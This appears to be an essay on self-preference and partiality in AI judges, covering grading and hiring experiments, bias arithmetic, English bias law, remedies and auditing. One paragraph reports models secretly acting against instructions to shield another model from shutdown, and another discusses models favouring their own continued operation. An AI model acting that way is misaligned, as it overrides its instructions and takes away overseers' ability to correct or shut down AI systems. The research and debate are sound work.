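In *The Republic*, Plato links partiality to what people call their own. In Book V, Socrates argues that a city falls into disorder when the same event leaves half of its people triumphant and the other half grieving. Such divisions commonly arise because people disagree about what is "mine" and "not mine". In the best-ordered city, most people apply these words to the same things, and the city is almost like one body, which suffers as a whole when a finger is hurt. Plato's remedy is for the city's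 guardians to have no private property or families of their own.

Rama praised Diella for having no cousins. Plato's guardians have no cousins of their own either, but only because they treat one another as kin. Plato's proposal works by giving them all the same attachments. The argument for an AI official instead assumes a decision-maker for whom nothing counts as "mine".

The experiments on assigned identity make that assumption doubtful for at least some models. When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it rated security software built on GPT at 5.74 out of 7 and the same software built on Gemini at 5.62. When they told it that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version at 5.60 and the Gemini version at 5.88. Two copies of the same model on the same committee could therefore disagree about what was "theirs", which is the disorder Plato describes.

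Plato's remedy would not be enough for an official who serves the public, because guardians who share all their attachments may still be unfair to anyone outside the group. Similarly, models that share a preference for model-written prose will tend to agree with one another, but their agreement does not help an applicant who wrote without AI.

### Four tests

Four changes to an experiment can help show why a judge favours something. Researchers can hide who produced it, swap the authorship labels, change what the favoured party stands to gain, or compare text by the judge's own model with text by other AI models. The table shows what should happen to the preference in each test, depending on the reason for it.

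| Reason for the favour | Hide the author | Swap the labels | Change the favoured party's gain | Compare own-model and other AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to oneself | Disappears | Follows the label | Rises and falls with the judge's own gain | Goes to whichever text brings the judge a gain |
| Connection with oneself | Disappears | Follows the label | Rises with the benefit to the connected party | Goes to own text, then perhaps to related models |
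| Membership of a group | Disappears | Follows the label | Depends partly on the lead over the other group | Goes to all AI text, if AI is the group |
| Taste | Remains | Stays with the text | Does not change | Goes to whichever text has the preferred features |

No single test can show why a judge favours a model's text. Hiding the author fails if the judge can recognise the style, and a narrow taste can look like loyalty if one model's text has most of the features the judge prefers. Swapping the author labels can distinguish taste from the other reasons, but it cannot distinguish gain from loyalty. To do that, researchers need to vary what the judge stands to gain or lose from its verdict.

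Researchers have run three of the four tests many times. In the blind comparisons of offers and résumés, model judges still favoured AI-written prose but did not consistently favour their own writing over that of other models. The results fit a shared taste in prose much better than they fit loyalty or the pursuit of gain.

The label effects are different because they persist when the text stays the same. In the story task of Chae and colleagues, calling a set of ingredients the judge's "own selection" raised its score whether or not this was true. All the sets came from AI models, so AI origin alone could not explain why a judge preferred one to another. A preference for things connected with oneself is a better description, and it also fits the finding that GPT-4o favoured the maker of whichever model it was told it was. The agents in the experiment by Wang and colleagues favoured anonymous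 members of "Group A", which resembles in-group partiality. But their group was a set of supposed students, and models do not seem to favour AI as a whole, since labelling a text as AI-written lowered its score in most tests.

None of the experiments on grading, shopping or hiring changed what a model stood to gain from a favourable verdict. Wang and colleagues varied the stakes for the recipients of points, but not for the agents making the choice. A direct test would keep the texts and labels fixed and vary whether a win brings a reward to the judge's own model, an unrelated model or a human author. If the judge were self-interested, only a reward to its own model would change the verdict. If all three rewards changed it equally, the judge would be responding to benefits for anyone.

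Potter and colleagues (2026) report in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that models in tests acted against their instructions to protect another model from shutdown. This is closer to loyalty, and a taste for a certain kind of prose can't explain it, because the other model had something to lose and protecting it conflicted with the assigned task. But Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, says the researchers do not know the cause. Possibilities include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overextended idea of harm and a real motive to preserve models. When Kahn's report was written, the researchers had also not studied whether models would do the same for a human employee facing dismissal. If models did, the behaviour would look more like concern for anyone under threat than partiality towards AI.

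### A cook, an examiner and a misinformed model

A cook enters a stew in a competition, is asked to judge the entries blind, and gives the prize to her own. She seasons her food until she likes it, so her stew suits her palate. She would have chosen an identical stew made by a rival. Her choice is a matter of taste, even though she collects the prize, because she didn't choose the stew in order to win.

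It is harder to tell whether a cook judging a contest is acting out of self-interest if she half-recognises her own stew. The organiser could test this by telling her that a rival had made it. If she then lowered her score, something besides flavour must have affected the first one. But even if she judged purely by flavour, the other contestants would have reason to complain, because her taste could still favour her own cooking. A model judge that prefers its own style is in the same position as the cook.

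An examiner might give higher marks to candidates from his old school and receive nothing in return. If covering the school's name on the papers ends the favouritism, it came from knowing the school, not from a taste for how the candidates write. If the favouritism continues, he may be rewarding a style of essay that he and the candidates all learned there, much like the model judges that favour text by models with similar training.

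If covering the name does end the favour, the examiner could still be acting from a personal connection, for example if he helps only the pupils of teachers he knew. If he helps anyone who attended, including people who arrived long after those teachers had left, membership is the better explanation. The boundary between personal connection and membership isn't sharp, because Broad's own examples include one's country, where most people are strangers to one another. Loyalty is easier to distinguish from gain. If the examiner sits on the school's board and its results affect his fees, researchers could remove the fees and see whether his marks change.

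In the third case, GPT-4o is told that it is Gemini and then favours Gemini. This could still be self-interest, even though it favours a competitor of the company that made GPT-4o. Motives depend on what people believe, including false beliefs about who benefits. For example, a man who wrongly believes that a will names him as heir can act out of greed.

The two cases differ once the mistake is corrected. The man loses his reason to care about the will, but he still has his debts, his plans and the rest of his life. When a new prompt tells GPT-4o that it is ChatGPT, it favours ChatGPT instead, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it keeps an interest in Gemini's success. Any interest here would belong to whichever model the prompt says GPT-4o is. This resembles self-referential altruism, except that anyone writing the prompt can change what the "self" refers to. Lehr and colleagues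 say that their results do not imply sentience, agency or free will.

### Is "self-interest" the right name?

People usually call an official self-serving because of the pattern of his decisions, without proof of what he feels. They would ask an official who usually favoured his own associates to step aside, even if he had never taken money. By that standard, some models are self-serving. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually favoured candidates and products connected with their assigned identity. When Lehr and colleagues repeated half of the tests with an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the self-aligned option still had a 64.9% chance of receiving the higher rating, less than a percentage point lower than in the full set.

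Supporters of the term can also point to rewards other than money, such as being chosen or kept in use. Lehr and colleagues are concerned about self-preservation. Theorists have usually expected an AI system to protect itself only once it is advanced enough to see that it can't achieve its goals if someone switches it off. If future models keep an association between "self" and "good", they could be inclined to favor their own continued operation without that reasoning. This is still a hypothesis, because the word-pairing and rating tests show the association and some of its effects on advice, but do not show a model making decisions to stay in operation.

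The main objection to calling this partiality self-interest is that a self-interested choice is made for some gain, and no experiment has shown that model judges' favour depends on one. The most consistent effect, the preference for AI-written offers, helps rival models about as much as the judge's own. Several competent judges in the study by Yang and colleagues rated their own answers too low. A judge that sought its own advantage would have no reason to do either. Lehr and colleagues accept that earlier findings of self-preference have an innocent explanation, in which a model writes in a certain style because it rates that style highly, and so would prefer its own answers for their style rather than because they are its own.

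On the present evidence, the objection is stronger. Calling the preference for AI-written prose self-interest implies a motive that the blind comparisons do not support. The effects of labels and assigned identities come closer to self-interest, but they are better described as loyalty to whatever the model has been told is its own. Even the finding about shutdown, if it reflects a real motive, shows a model favouring another model. Broad would have classed this as a form of altruism if it depended on a connection between the two. Models may judge without self-interest, as the argument for an AI official concludes, but this is not enough to support the argument, because loyalty and taste can also make a judge unfair.

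### What is new about it

People have long written about partiality that brings no personal gain, as in Plato's account of the guardians and Tajfel's experiments with teenagers. Tastes that benefit the judge's own kind are not new either. An examiner who grew up with a certain accent may think it sounds more intelligent than others, without any wish to help the people who have it. Lehr and colleagues also list earlier studies in which language models imitated human in-group favouritism.

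Language models are unusual in that someone else can change what they treat as "self". Lehr and colleagues point out that a comparable experiment on people would be unethical and impractical, since people normally keep a fairly stable identity. With a language model, a researcher can keep the judge and the case fixed and change only who the judge is told it is. A company that deploys the model can do the same, whereas a government can choose an official with few relatives but can't change which family he belongs to.

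Shared taste among language models differs from shared taste among human examiners mainly in being more widespread. Examiners from different schools have different preferences, so a mixed panel will cancel some of them out, but a panel of models with the same taste will not.

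## What the bias would mean for an AI that allocates goods or judges disputes

A judge with no self-interest can still wrongly deny someone a job, a grant or a favorable verdict. The harm a bias does depends on its size, how scarce the goods are, and how many cases the same model decides.

### A small boost in a contest for 100 places

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any real model. Two groups of 1,000 applicants compete for 100 places. The groups are equally able, and their scores follow the same normal distribution, with most near the average and few far above it. A fair judge gives each group about 50 places.

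Now suppose the judge adds 0.2 standard deviations to every score in one group, perhaps because its members wrote their applications with AI. On a test where the standard deviation is 15 points, that would be 3 points. The cut-off *t* that fills exactly 100 places satisfies

1,000 × P(*Z* > *t*) + 1,000 × P(*Z* > *t* − 0.2) = 100,

where *Z* is a normally distributed score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The solution is about 1.75. Applicants in the other group need a true score 1.75 standard deviations above the average, while favoured applicants need only 1.55. The favoured group gets about 60 places and the other group about 40.

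The boost would be hard to notice in a single comparison. If someone picked one applicant at random from each group, the favoured one would have the higher score 56% of the time instead of 50%. The effect is larger at the top because the bell curve falls steeply there, so a small shift changes the number of people above the cut-off by a large proportion. The favoured group would get about 54% of the places if there were 1,000, but about 64% if there were only ten.

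The institution would hardly notice either. Although the other group loses a fifth of its places, the ten applicants who lose out are on average only about 0.1 standard deviations better than the ten who replace them, so the average quality of the 100 winners falls by about 0.01 standard deviations.

Published measurements of bias don't translate directly into such a boost. The 65.6% chance of a higher rating that Lehr and colleagues found for self-aligned options doesn't necessarily imply a larger boost than the 56% in the example, because it comes from ratings of nearly identical files, which vary much less than ratings of different applicants would. To predict the effect on real places, researchers would need to measure the boost against the spread of scores among real applicants.

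### The same error in every case

In the example, every favoured applicant gets the same boost, as would happen if one model scored them all. Human officials differ from one another, so suppose 100 of them share the work, and each leans towards one group or the other by about 0.2 standard deviations, with no common direction. The average of independent errors shrinks with the square root of their number, so the overall lean would typically be 0.2/√100 = 0.02, and the places would split about 51 to 49.

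This cancelling is only partial, because officials from similar backgrounds share some prejudices. It also helps the group more than the individual, since an applicant who meets a hostile official is still treated unjustly. But that applicant can usually try elsewhere. If five employers would each reject a borderline applicant half of the time, and they decide independently, the probability that all five reject the applicant is 1/32, or about 3%. If all five use one model that always gives the same verdict, the probability is 50%.

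Switching to another model may not avoid a bias. *DRAssist* (2025), a prototype system for resolving disputes, used several language models to predict the stronger party in disputes over car insurance and internet domain names. In the domain-name cases, every model leaned towards the complainant, the party trying to take the name from its current holder. A holder who objected to one of these models would have gained little from switching to another, though this bias is unrelated to AI authorship.

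A constant error is at least easier to correct than a hundred different ones, because once someone has measured it, a single correction can remove it from every later case.

### Three kinds of dispute

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that AI arbitrators could settle business disputes faster and more cheaply than people, and could help when the parties can't find a person they both accept as impartial. It also identifies flawed judgments as a problem, because courts get much of their legitimacy from rules that hold judges accountable, and AI systems have no obvious equivalent.

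Partiality towards AI could affect such an arbitrator differently depending on who the parties are. Suppose a customer demands a refund from a company whose AI agent made the sale and now defends it. The available experiments give little reason to fear that the arbitrator would side with the agent because it is also an AI. Labelling a text as AI-written usually lowers its score, and the agents in the points experiment treated the other group fairly when they believed it was human. However, neither experiment involved a dispute. The company's agent would also write its own submissions, so the customer could still be at a disadvantage if the arbitrator prefers AI-written prose.

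In another kind of dispute, both parties are people, but only one used AI to write. The closest evidence comes from hiring, where judges strongly preferred a polished summary to the applicant's original even when the facts were nearly the same. In a dispute, the judge has more to consider, such as a contract, dates and the law, so style should matter less. It would matter most when the evidence is evenly balanced. The effect wouldn't necessarily favour the stronger party, because the person who uses AI may be the one who can't afford a lawyer.

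Evidence from legal work is thin. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the written qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public tenders. GPT-4o, given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, then marked their answers. Its scores for style and language were similar to the human examiners', but its scores for logic and the use of legal provisions were much higher. It also largely overlooked weaknesses that the examiners had pointed out. Because GPT-4o marked no human candidates' work, the result could reflect general leniency or poor legal judgment as easily as a preference for AI-written work.

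*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a setup closer to a courtroom. Its model judges received the facts, a summary of the legal issue and arguments for both parties. But models wrote the arguments for both sides, so a preference for AI prose would not have favored either. A direct test of that preference could use the same design but have a lawyer write one side's arguments, with the lawyer arguing each position half of the time.

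The third kind of dispute involves the model's own developer, for example when a customer sues OpenAI and a GPT model judges the claim. The closest evidence is from Lehr and colleagues, who found that models favour the company behind their assigned identity. In the word-pairing task, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.2% in favour of Google over OpenAI when told it was Gemini, and 44.0% when told it was ChatGPT. GPT-4o, when told it was ChatGPT, rated a medical chatbot as safer if GPT powered it than if Gemini did (4.77 versus 4.61 on a seven-point scale). Pairing words with company names is very different from deciding a lawsuit, and a model might well be more careful with a real claim. But a developer has other ways to influence the outcome, since it trains the model and may control its instructions.

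### AI arbitration in use

At least one large arbitration body already offers an AI arbitrator. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division opened theirs to two-party construction disputes that need no hearing, as AAA-ICDR (2025) announced. They trained the system on the association's past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Both parties must choose to use it. The parties check the system's summary of their submissions, then a human arbitrator reviews the proposed outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award. The association plans to extend the service to other industries and larger claims.

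According to AAA-ICDR's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025), early tests showed cases finishing 20 to 25% faster and costing at least 35% less. The association makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting errors. Its launch announcement reports no test of whether the system treats submissions written by people and by AI alike. Such a test would be useful because parties in documents-only cases communicate with the arbitrator only in writing.

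Human responsibility is also hard to verify from outside. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI. It also raises the question of how to detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious sign of it, such as an invented precedent.

### How the law treats an interested judge

English courts can disqualify a judge for having an interest in a case, without proof of a corrupt motive or a wrong result. In *Dimes v Proprietors of the Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. Lord Campbell accepted that the shares had not influenced Cottenham in the slightest, but held that nobody may judge a case in which they have an interest. The Lords then considered the dispute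 themselves, and the company still won.

The House of Lords extended this rule beyond money in the second *Pinochet* decision, for which it gave its reasons in January 1999. The Lords had earlier ruled three to two that the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet had no immunity from arrest and extradition. Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was an unpaid director of a charity controlled by Amnesty International, which had joined the case to argue against Pinochet. Nobody alleged that Hoffmann was actually biased, but the Lords set the ruling aside because a judge who promotes a cause together with one of the parties is in effect judging his own case.

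*Porter v Magill* (2001) settled the test for less direct connections. A court must ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see "a real possibility that the tribunal was biased". The case concerned an auditor who had announced provisional findings against local politicians at a press conference. The Lords found no real possibility of bias, so an awkward appearance is not enough by itself.

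These rules avoid the question of motive for practical reasons. A court can check who owns shares or sits on a board, but it can't see what a judge was thinking. If it waited for proof of a bad motive, most biased decisions would stand. Replacing a judge does little harm by comparison, and it lets the losing side trust the result.

The same reasoning can apply to an AI judge even if we don't know whether models have interests. When the model's developer is a party to the dispute, it has a clear interest in the outcome, and its control over the model is reason enough to use another judge, even if the model turned out to be perfectly fair to the developer.

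A preference for AI prose fits the rules less well. An informed observer who knew the results of the blind tests might see a real possibility of bias in a close case where only one party had used AI. But human judges also respond to good writing, and the law doesn't disqualify them for it. The difference is that human tastes vary, so a litigant who loses before one judge may do better on appeal.

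Disqualification works only if someone without the same interest can take over. A judge with no shares in the canal company could replace Lord Cottenham, but if every available model has the same bias, replacing one with another does not remove it. English law allows an interested judge to sit when no one else can, but that exception would not apply to an AI judge as long as human judges are available. A party can also waive an objection to a judge, much as the parties in the construction cases agree to an AI arbitrator, but that consent means little if nobody has told them about the bias.

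### Remedies and their measured effects

If changing the model is not enough, an institution can change the texts, the instructions or the procedure. The table gives the main measured results. The tests used different tasks and measures, so readers can't use the figures to rank the remedies.

| Remedy and judge | What the figure measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One style for both answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Votes for own answer beyond the reference rate | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
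| One style for both answers, Llama 3.1 70B | Same | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| One style for both answers, Qwen2.5 7B | Same | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| One style for both answers, Qwen2.5 72B | Same | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Instruction to ignore who wrote the text, GPT-4o | Bias for own résumé summary over a human one | 82 points | 61 points |
| Instruction to ignore who wrote the text, Llama 3.3 70B | Same | 79 points | 30 points |
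| Instruction to ignore who wrote the text, DeepSeek-V3 | Same | 72 points | 60 points |
| Vote with two small models, GPT-4o | Same | 82 points | 30 points |
| Vote with two small models, Llama 3.3 70B | Same | 79 points | 23 points |
| Vote with two small models, DeepSeek-V3 | Same | 72 points | 29 points |
| Instruction to be neutral, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Chance of a higher rating for the self-aligned option | 65.6% | 64.9% |

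Removing names and labels prevents the judge from reacting to them. This takes little effort, and the large effects of false labels are a good reason to do it. An institution should also avoid telling the judge which model it is. But hiding authorship can't remove a preference for AI prose, because the judges in the résumé and product experiments showed that preference without being told who had written what.

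An institution could have a model rewrite both submissions in one style before the judge sees them. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of AI-written answers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in an attractive style for the Llama judges and a humorous one for the Qwen judges. Self-preference fell by roughly 30 to 60%, and the remainder suggests that judges also respond to the content of their own answers. To check that the meaning had survived, the researchers compared numerical representations of the texts, but this method could miss a changed date or a dropped condition.

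Their experiment did not include human writing, where rewriting should in principle help more because both texts would reach the judge in AI prose. Rewriting would also shift the "gate tax" from applicants to the institution. In a dispute, however, the exact words of a witness or a contract can be at issue, so the parties would need to approve the rewritten version, and the judge would still need the original evidence.

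When Lehr and colleagues gave models a general instruction to be neutral, the bias was unchanged in five of the six sets of ratings they repeated and slightly smaller in one. (The 65.6% in the table comes from all twelve original sets, so even the small drop is uncertain.) Xu and colleagues had more success with a specific instruction, which told models judging résumés not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written them and to look only at the content. The bias fell by 49 points for Llama but by only 12 for DeepSeek-V3, so an institution couldn't assume that the same instruction would work on its own model.

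Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. Since the judges showed no consistent preference for their own summaries over other models', the instruction may instead have made them give less weight to polished prose in general.

Roytburg and colleagues found that asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced unearned self-preference in some judges but increased it in Qwen models, and tended to increase it on the MMLU knowledge questions. A judge that starts from a mistaken belief may use the extra reasoning to build a longer argument for it.

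Yang and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning sometimes raised self-preference slightly. A more structured method worked better. The judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority choice became the verdict. Judging each criterion separately is meant to stop an appealing style from deciding the whole verdict. Across four strongly biased judges, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still recognise clearly better answers. Most of the gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%; the other three improved by less than 20% on average. The method also costs more to run, and its effect on judges that underrate their own work is unknown, since all four overrated theirs.

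**Other judges and voting.** Using a judge from another model family makes sense when two AI systems compete, because it removes self-preference and same-family preference. It helps much less when a person competes with an AI-written text, since Żatuchin found that the models largely shared the same preferences. Voting can strengthen a shared preference. If three judges each choose the AI text 80% of the time and decide independently, the majority will choose it 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or about 90% of the time.

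The vote that Xu and colleagues tested removed 60 to 71% of the bias, which appears to contradict this. But they deliberately added two small models with little or no bias, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and these may be poor judges. Yang and colleagues found that the 3B model picked the clearly better of two answers only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Random votes would reduce the panel's bias without improving its judgment. Suppose both small models choose by coin toss. The large model's choice then stands unless both vote against it, which happens a quarter of the time. If the large model prefers its own summary in 91% of pairs, the panel will choose that summary in 0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 70.5% of them, and the bias falls from 82 points to 41. By the same arithmetic, if the large model were right 90% of the time, the panel would be right 70% of the time. If the two small models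 often voted alike because they shared a position bias, they would overrule the large one more often and the panel's bias would fall further. Yang and colleagues tested the 3B model on everyday requests, and it may do better on résumés. But Xu and colleagues' comparison shows only how much the bias fell. An employer would also need to know whether the panel still picked the better candidate.

**Human review.** A person can catch errors that a model misses, as the Polish examiners did with the legal reasoning. But a reviewer who has seen the model's verdict may not catch them. Zheng and colleagues' experts were sometimes willing to give up their own choice for GPT-4's, and Lehr and colleagues cite research showing that biased AI recommendations lead to biased human decisions. A reviewer who reaches a view before seeing the model's would provide a more independent check, but this would save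 much less time.

In allocation, it also matters which cases people review. Xu and colleagues point out that mistakes in a first round of screening are unequal, because a weak candidate who gets through will still face an interview, while a good one who is rejected won't be considered again. If people check only the 100 winners in the example above, they will see 100 strong applicants and miss the ten who should have been among them. Reviewers would also have to examine a sample of the rejected applications, especially those near the cut-off.

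None of these remedies would help much with errors that come from incompetence, which call for a judge that is better at the task. Roytburg and colleagues warn that interventions against self-preference may target ordinary uncertainty, which accounted for most of what earlier studies had measured.

### Rerunning a case with the authors swapped

Supporters of AI judges can argue that a model is easier to audit than a person. An auditor can give a model the same case twice, change only the name on each submission, and see whether the verdict changes. A person would remember the case, so studies of human discrimination have to compare decisions by many people, such as employers. Those studies reveal a general pattern more easily than a fault in one decision.

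Repeating a test on a model is also cheap. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. An auditor will often need many trials. Suppose an AI judge sides with the tenant in a close dispute 60% of the time under one label and 50% under the other. The auditor would need nearly 400 runs with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, which is more than anyone could ask of a human judge.

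A single rerun proves little, because verdicts can change for reasons unrelated to authorship, such as the order of the answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus each changed more than 45% of their verdicts when the two answers were swapped. In 27 runs of the offers experiment for which Żatuchin could recover the order of choices, position determined the choice on 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%.

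Position can also distort the result of an audit that shows every pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less often than other models' descriptions overall, but two points more often among the items where its verdict was the same in both orders. Its choice had depended on position for 72% of the items with its own descriptions and 26% of the others. This pulled the overall rate for its own descriptions towards 50% and made the model look biased against itself.

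Swapping names also tests only for the effect of names. A judge that prefers AI prose would give the same verdict after the swap, because the text stays the same, and would therefore appear fair. To detect that preference, an auditor would have to swap the styles instead, with the tenant's submission in AI prose and the landlord's in plain human writing in one version, and the styles reversed in another. The facts and arguments must stay the same, and a person should check that they have. Comparing several judges on the same answer, as Ansari and colleagues did, can reveal a model that rates its own answers unusually highly, but not a bias that all the models share.

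The hardest part of an audit is testing the judge as deployed. GPT-4o's preference for its own name appeared or disappeared depending on the system prompt, so an auditor without the operator's full instructions could certify a judge that behaves differently in use. Lehr and colleagues ask developers to be more open about how a model's operating environment affects its behaviour.

Model updates create a similar problem, because a newer version can behave quite unlike the one that passed the tests. DeepSeek's self-preference, for example, was near zero in one version and strong in a later one. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the tests regularly. Xu and colleagues propose that outside auditors of hiring systems measure self-preference alongside discrimination against demographic groups, and that employers disclose when they use AI to screen applicants. For such an audit to be meaningful,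 the operator would have to record the exact model version, the full instructions and any rewriting step, and let the auditor run the same combination.

With that access, auditing a model for the effects of labels, order and assigned identity is easier than auditing a person, because the auditor can easily change each one while keeping the rest of the case fixed. The advantage is smaller when testing for a preference in prose style, because the auditor must first produce two versions that differ only in style. If the operator can change the model or its instructions without notice, a past audit is a weaker guide to the next verdict than a human judge's record would be, since people seldom change so much overnight.
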